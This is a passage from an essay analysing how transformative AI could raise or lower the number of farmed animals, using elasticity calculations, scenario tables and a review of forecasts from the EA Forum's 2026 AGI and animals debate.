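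The strongest objection is that farms and food companies leave even cheap improvements undone. According to Li, machines that sort eggs by sex before they hatch had only 5% of the European market by 2024, after five years on sale, even though they spare hatcheries from killing male chicks. Some improvements that would pay for themselves go undone too. According to FarmingUK, a case of lameness costs £330, yet lame cows on the farms in the treatment trial typically waited two months for care.

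Competition explains part of this. Yaman (2024), in *How to Be a Techno-Optimist for Animals*, writes that any accommodation for animals "faces immense competitive pressure to be removed." In early 2025, British pig farmers' margins were so thin that a farmer who spent 1% more on the pigs without getting a higher price would have made a loss. Richer customers don't change that unless they can tell which farm spent the money, or the law makes every farm spend it. Certification can work like a law, as it did with sexed semen in Britain.

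Wealth could make such rules easier to pass, because voters would give up less. But much of the growth in demand would come from people who are still fairly poor, and for them a 9% higher price could matter. Tucker-Davis argues that a factory farm can't become humane, because a farm that gave its animals enough space, freedom and individual care would no longer be a factory farm. That is partly a matter of definition, but the difference between cheap and expensive improvements is real.

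Transformative AI would make animal care cheap, because robots could check every bird each day, clean the litter and treat minor injuries for almost nothing. Giving birds more space and letting them grow more slowly would still be relatively expensive, because both take more land for barns, pasture and feed.

Slower growth also means more animals alive at any given time for the same amount of meat. If broilers took 56 days to reach slaughter weight instead of 42, and a 9% higher price cut sales by 6%, farms would hold about 25% more birds. Average suffering would have to fall by about a fifth to offset that. The healthier breeds might well suffer that much less, but if their lives were still bad overall, the extra birds would offset part of the gain.

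## What the forces add up to under different AI futures

Cheaper food, higher incomes and better yields would act at once, and their effects multiply. The table below gives numbers for two illustrative futures, using the earlier formula, c^(−e) · m^n / y. In the modest AI future, AI is useful but fairly ordinary. In the abundance future, AI makes most goods cheap and triples incomes, but people still live and eat much as they do now.

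| | Modest AI | Abundance |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of animal food, from farm to shop | −15% | −60% |
| Size of own-price elasticity | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average income | +20% | × 3 |
| Income elasticity | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Food per animal | +5% | +10% |
| **Animal food that people buy** | +19% | +80% |
| **Number of animals** | +13% | +63% |
| **Fall in demand that would cancel the rise** | 11% | 39% |

The arithmetic is:

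- Modest AI: 0.85^(−0.6) × 1.2^0.4 / 1.05 = 1.129
- Abundance: 0.4^(−0.4) × 3^0.2 / 1.1 = 1.634
- Fall in demand needed: 1 − 1/1.129 = 11%, and 1 − 1/1.634 = 39%

The last line is the share of demand that alternative proteins would have to take to leave the number of animals unchanged. (Average suffering per animal would have to fall by the same percentages to keep total suffering level.) A limit on supply weakens the effects of both cheaper production and lost demand, so it barely changes these shares. With a supply elasticity of 2, they are 10% and 38%.

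The 15% cost saving is about three times what today's farm software could achieve under generous assumptions, so reaching it in the modest case would also require robots in slaughterhouses and warehouses. The 60% saving is roughly what would result if every input except land became free and land rents tripled. The income elasticity of 0.2 is close to the one implied by the difference in meat eating between rich and poor Europeans.

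Both cases compare a world with AI to the same year without it, but the number of animals is rising even without AI. The OECD's outlook implies about 18% more chickens killed by 2035. With that growth, alternatives would have to take about 25% of demand in the modest case and 48% in the abundant one to bring the number back to today's level. They would also have to take a similar share from every animal food, because replacing only beef and milk would hardly reduce the number of animals.

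The result also depends on how farmers get more food from each animal. If animals reach the same weight sooner, the 63% applies only to the number alive at one time, and the number killed would rise by the full 80%.

### Which inputs matter most

Here is the abundant case again, with one input changed at a time:

| Input changed | Lower result | Higher result |
|---|---|---|
| Income elasticity | 0 gives +31% | 0.5 gives +127% |
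| Cost | −30% gives +31% | −80% gives +116% |
| Size of own-price elasticity | 0.2 gives +36% | 0.7 gives +115% |
| Income | × 1.5 gives +42% | × 10 gives +108% |
| Food per animal | +50% gives +20% | No change gives +80% |
| Demand lost to alternatives | 60% gives −35% | None gives +63% |

Income elasticity has the widest range apart from the demand lost to alternatives, because it depends on whose incomes rise. An elasticity of 0.2 might suit Europe but is far too low if incomes triple in Africa.

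Higher yields could cancel the whole rise only if the food produced per animal grew by 80%. American chicken breeders and farmers tripled the meat produced per year of a chicken's life, but that took more than 70 years. At twice their historical pace, an 80% gain would take about 19 years.

Loss of demand to alternatives is the only input in this table that turns the rise into a fall, and it is also the one we know least about. The modest case is less sensitive, giving 8% to 19% more animals for own-price elasticities from 0.3 to 0.9.

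### Will numbers rise before they fall?

Farmers can already buy sensors, feeding software and milking robots, but cultivated chicken is not yet sold at the price of ordinary chicken. The number of farmed animals could therefore rise for some years even if alternatives eventually outcompete animal products.

The tools on sale today would add little alone, perhaps 3 billion chickens a year under generous assumptions. A large rise would require either much richer shoppers or cheap robots, and cheap robots would help build tanks for alternative proteins as well as barns. *Incumbents Might Be Replaced During AI Takeoff, Including in Animal Agriculture* leaves open how much AI that can do only cognitive work would change farming, and suggests that an industrial explosion, in which robots and factories rapidly build more robots and factories, has more potential to disrupt it.

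If the thinking machines come first, alternative proteins could gain ground, since AI could speed up the research on them while barns stayed about as expensive as they are now. But incomes could also rise during that period. McKay (2026), in *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI*, warns that people may get rich before alternatives are widely available and familiar, and that the extra demand would then go to conventional farms. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people.)

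How long might the gap last? Suppose AI has just become good enough to run cultivated meat research by itself.

- **Research:** A full trial takes about a month, so twelve trials in a row take a year.
- **Approval:** If AI cuts 6 to 12 months from today's process, approval takes 18 to 24 months in the first countries.
- **Construction:** Cancelling the rise in the abundant case would take about 250 million tonnes of cultivated meat a year, or 37,000 plants like the one Humbird priced. If companies started with ten plants and doubled the number every year, they would need twelve years. If they doubled it every three months, they would need three.

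That adds up to between 5 and 15 years, although some of the steps could overlap. Optimists think construction could take only a couple of years, because companies could build many factories at once and people who got rich from AI could pay for them. Plant-based and fermented foods could also shorten the gap, since they are already much closer to competing on price.

Consumers could lengthen it. McKay compares cultivated meat to genetically modified crops, which many people still distrust. Faster production might slow acceptance if cultivated meat filled supermarkets before shoppers got used to the idea, because sceptics could say that companies were pushing it on people before anyone knew the long-term effects.

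If the rise in the abundant case took 15 years, the number of animals would grow by about 3.3% a year. At that rate, a five-year gap would add extra animal-years equal to about 0.4 years of today's farming, and a ten-year gap would add 1.8 years' worth, over four times as much. The number of animals would start to fall only once alternatives took more than about 3% of the remaining market each year.

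Barns built during the gap wouldn't do much to keep farms open later. Housing is only about 9% of the cost of raising a Dutch chicken, and farmers must keep buying feed and chicks. So a farmer who had already paid for a barn would stop producing once the price fell about 9% below the full cost. Laws could keep farms open longer. Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West (2025), in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, point out that the US government buys surplus farm products. If an AI system enforced a rule like that indefinitely, farms could stay in business even if hardly anyone ate what they produced.

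Given the difference in speed, Moulange and McAuliffe argue that work on regulation, politics and consumers may become relatively more important if AI shortens the technical work.

### What forecasters have said

Few people have published probabilities for these outcomes, and most of those who have are bloggers and animal advocates. Their numbers are rough guesses, but their reasoning is useful.

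The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, in *Intergalactic Torture Chambers*, gives an 80% chance that someone finds a way to make meat without farming animals. If that happens, the essay gives a 70% chance that the new meat displaces factory farming:

0.8 × 0.7 = 56%

The 70% is a compromise. Only about 13% of people in the US and UK say they would prefer cultivated meat to ordinary meat, and some US states have banned it, but people often come to trust a technology after it arrives, as they did with computers. The essay puts the overall chance that factory farms are eventually abolished at about 60%, which leaves only four percentage points for all other routes combined.

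That seems low, because the essay itself describes a moral movement that won against strong economic interests. It cites the philosopher William MacAskill's point that slavery was profitable and growing when Britain abolished it, and that compensating slave owners cost the government about 40% of its yearly spending. *Not inevitable, not impossible* (Bollard, 2025) also rejects both the view that factory farming will end by itself and the view that nothing can end it.

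A commenter on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, accepts the 80% but lowers the second step to 40%, which gives 32% overall. The commenter sees no evidence that most people would prefer cultivated meat once it and conventional meat are both nearly free. This forecast is for a somewhat different outcome. It assumes that humans still exist, and it requires only that most of the world's meat be cultivated or made in some other way without living animals.

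The disagreement over that one step is enough to change the sign of a simple forecast. Suppose alternatives either end animal farming completely or have no effect, and that the number of animals otherwise rises by 63%. Then the average over both outcomes is:

| Chance that alternatives win | Expected change in the number of animals |
|---|---|
| 56% | −28% |
| 39% | No change |
| 32% | +11% |

No one expects a future that matches either average. The calculation also overstates what the 32% forecast implies, because it treats supplying most of the world's meat as supplying all of it.

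Another post on the forum gives at least a 20% chance that transformative AI will produce a technical roadmap for competitive cultivated meat within about 15 years. Animal cells take no more than a few days to divide, so automated laboratories could run many experiments, and researchers could work on cells, tanks and scaffolds at the same time. According to the post, the roadmap would not be enough to end animal farming, because companies would still have to build the factories and persuade people to eat the meat.

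The lowest number, 11%, comes from McKay's post, where it is an example and not a prediction. McKay multiplies a 95% chance that AI solves the science by an 85% chance that manufacturing is affordable, a 50% chance that regulators move much faster, a 40% chance that political opposition eases and a 70% chance that consumers accept the product.

Multiplying the probabilities like this understates the chance of success if overcoming one obstacle makes overcoming the others more likely. For example, if regulators always sped up when political opposition eased, the same numbers would give a 23% chance. A commenter on the post also objected that none of these outcomes is permanent, since countries can ban a product and later allow it again. Alternatives also don't have to replace animal products everywhere to matter. In the modest case, taking 11% of demand would cancel the rise.

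At the other extreme, Matt Reardon is reportedly about 99% certain that factory farming will end if transformative AI arrives. He argues that a civilisation with superintelligence and access to space would have far more valuable uses for its land, energy and materials than raising animals, so farming them would survive only if people were obsessed with keeping an old tradition.

According to the reply that gives 32%, this depends on whose idea of value is assumed. People could already feed themselves more efficiently on soybeans, but most prefer meat. If AI serves people who want meat, producing meat is a good use of resources by their standards.

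### The EA Forum's debate

From March 23 to 29, 2026, the forum debated whether AGI that goes well for humans will probably go well for animals. Tremlett (2026), in *AGI & Animals Debate Week*, defined "probably" as a 70% chance. The week produced 18 dedicated posts, according to *Best of: AGI & Animals Debate Week*.

Users voted on a scale from disagreement to agreement. In the discussion thread *AGI & Animals* (2026), participant Steven Rouk describes the result as a slight majority for disagreement. The votes clustered around "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree", with few at "mostly agree".

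Simon Eckerström Liedholm, who works on wild animal welfare, put the chance of a good outcome for animals at about 30%. He thinks AGI that goes well for humans would probably follow something like the values of an average person today, which allow a great deal of suffering on farms. According to *AGI & Animals Symposium*, Aidan Kankyoku put the chance at about 70% but still wants advocates to work on the remaining risk.

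Jim Buhler took neither side, because he thinks the arguments point in both directions and nobody can weigh them reliably. He also pointed out that AI safety work could preserve factory farming, since farming would end if AI killed everyone.

The debate covered all animals, and many voters thought mostly about wild ones, so the result isn't a forecast for farms. Here are the published numbers together:

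| Who | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Matt Reardon | About 99% | Factory farming ends if transformative AI arrives |
| Aidan Kankyoku | 70% | AGI goes well for animals if it goes well for humans |
| *Intergalactic Torture Chambers* | About 60% | Factory farms are eventually abolished |
| The reply to that essay | 32% | Most meat comes from something other than living animals |
| Simon Eckerström Liedholm | 30% | AGI goes well for animals, mainly wild ones, if it goes well for humans |
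| The post about a roadmap | Over 20% | AI delivers a technical roadmap within about 15 years |

People who work on AI safety seem more confident than animal advocates that AI will end factory farming. Advocates may be biased towards thinking their work will still matter, and many have thought less about how strange the future could get. But they have seen more of the public's hostility to cultivated meat.

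### Is there a stable middle?

The most serious objection to the abundant case is that nothing like it could last. The case assumes AI powerful enough to triple incomes and cut the cost of food by 60%, but leaves shoppers, supermarkets, governments and farms much as they are. Some people think only two futures are plausible, one where AI progress slows or stops and the world stays fairly familiar, and one where superintelligence changes it beyond recognition. They see no stable state in between where AI is transformative and farming persists.

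The argument assumes that an AI with general intelligence can do any intellectual job, so it can do the work of regulators, lobbyists, campaigners and ministers as well as speed up cultivated meat research. If nearly everyone lost their job to machines, today's political system might not survive, so it makes little sense to ask whether the farm lobby would still get its way.

The speed of change makes this more likely. If AIs think 100 times as fast as people, they do 500 years' worth of thinking in five years. Someone in England in 1520 could not have predicted how people would eat in 2020 from the price of mutton. An AI able to design machines that copy themselves could easily grow meat more cheaply than any farm.

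McKay's post left out futures in which AI transforms institutions, because there is so little to base an analysis on. One commenter objected that the post's list of obstacles assumes institutions stay the same, which is also a prediction, and an unlikely one. McKay acknowledged that most of the post's conclusions would fail if superintelligence followed soon after AGI.

Vaintrob and West reach a similar view. They expect little about the world to be the same by 2035. They think animals will eventually lose their economic value because some technology will probably replace farmed animals, as tractors replaced oxen and the telegraph replaced messenger pigeons. They advise advocates to give almost no weight to benefits that arrive more than about ten years from now, unless there is a specific reason to expect them to last. Their review took only two or three days, and they call its conclusions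 best guesses.

The comparison with oxen is imperfect because nobody cared whether an ox or a tractor had pulled the plough for their grain, but some people do care whether their meat came from an animal. A perfect copy might not satisfy them. Vaintrob and West allow for this by saying that nostalgia could keep some farms going.

Bollard challenged their position in a comment by listing six possible worlds in 2050 and asking whether a promise by McDonald's to use cage-free eggs would still matter in each. The futures in which it wouldn't, he wrote, didn't seem obviously more likely than the others. Michael Dickens disagreed and gave his own rough probabilities:

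| World in 2050 | Dickens's estimate |
|---|---|
| No biological humans | 65% (50% everyone dies, 15% people live on as software or similar) |
| Humans remain, but food is completely different | 15% |
| Radical change, but people eat similar food | Low |
| AGI turns out to be about as important as the internet | Almost zero |
| No AGI | 15% |

These numbers leave about a 5% chance that the world changes radically but food stays familiar. So if AGI arrives and not everyone dies, farming like today's survives in about one case in seven (5% out of 35%). But much of his overall probability that farming ends comes from human extinction, which few people would count as a success for animals.

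The objection is a good reason not to use the abundant case as a forecast for 2100. At most, the abundant case describes a transition that might last a few years or a few decades. But an unpredictable future doesn't make the end of animal farming certain. To be nearly certain of that, we would also have to assume that nobody with power and resources will want animal products, which depends on what people or AIs value.

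### Why farming might persist

Most of the same people would still be alive after even a very rapid change. In a comment on Vaintrob and West's review, Michael St Jules doubts that people's tastes and values would change much in ten years. If AI also helped people live much longer, old habits could last longer too.

AI could try to change people's minds, but it might also help them keep their beliefs. Someone who loves the idea of traditional farming could ignore an AI that recommends cultivated meat and switch to one that agrees with them. People also sometimes protect old arrangements after technology has removed the need for them. Vaintrob and West give the example of American dockworkers who still collect pay for work that machines now do.

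Max Taylor argues in *How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI?* that the outcome depends on who controls a powerful AI and what they ask it to improve. A meat company or a government close to the farm lobby might ask for more efficient animal farming rather than the most efficient food system. The AI might then replace cows with fish because fish need less feed. By the earlier figures, a tonne of salmon takes about 80 times as many animal-years as a tonne of beef.

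Some biological humans would probably remain even if most people became digital or machines made nearly all important decisions. A few participants in these debates compare them to the Amish, who live traditionally inside a modern economy. Even a small group could keep many animals. If the population stayed the same and one person in twenty ate three times as much chicken as today's average person, while everyone else ate none, farmers would kill about 12 billion chickens a year. That is 85% fewer than now, but more than the US kills today.

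The largest numbers come from speculation about space. *Intergalactic Torture Chambers* multiplies today's annual slaughter by 10^21 stars, 1,000 planets per star and a trillion years to get 8 × 10^46 animals. That calculation assumes that humans settle those planets and farm animals there much as they do on Earth. Machines would be much cheaper to send and would create no demand for meat. Even a small chance of so many animals might matter morally, but the estimate is almost no help in predicting how many farmed animals there will be this century.

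Finally, AI might be slower or less powerful than the objection assumes. *AI does not absolve us of helping animals* predicts that cautious regulators will sharply limit its use over the coming decades, as they did with nuclear power. The comparison is imperfect, because a nuclear plant takes years to build while anyone with enough computers can copy software. A country that restricted AI would also worry about rivals that didn't. But regulators can slow robots, factories and new foods more easily than software, and these would have to change before farming did.

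Another commenter on Vaintrob and West's review saw a more than 50% chance that AGI's impact will take over ten years or won't be so radical. If so, the modest calculation is a better guide to the next decade than the abundant one or the scenario in which farming ends. Slower progress would also give a younger generation with different views on meat more time to replace an older one before robots made animal products very cheap.
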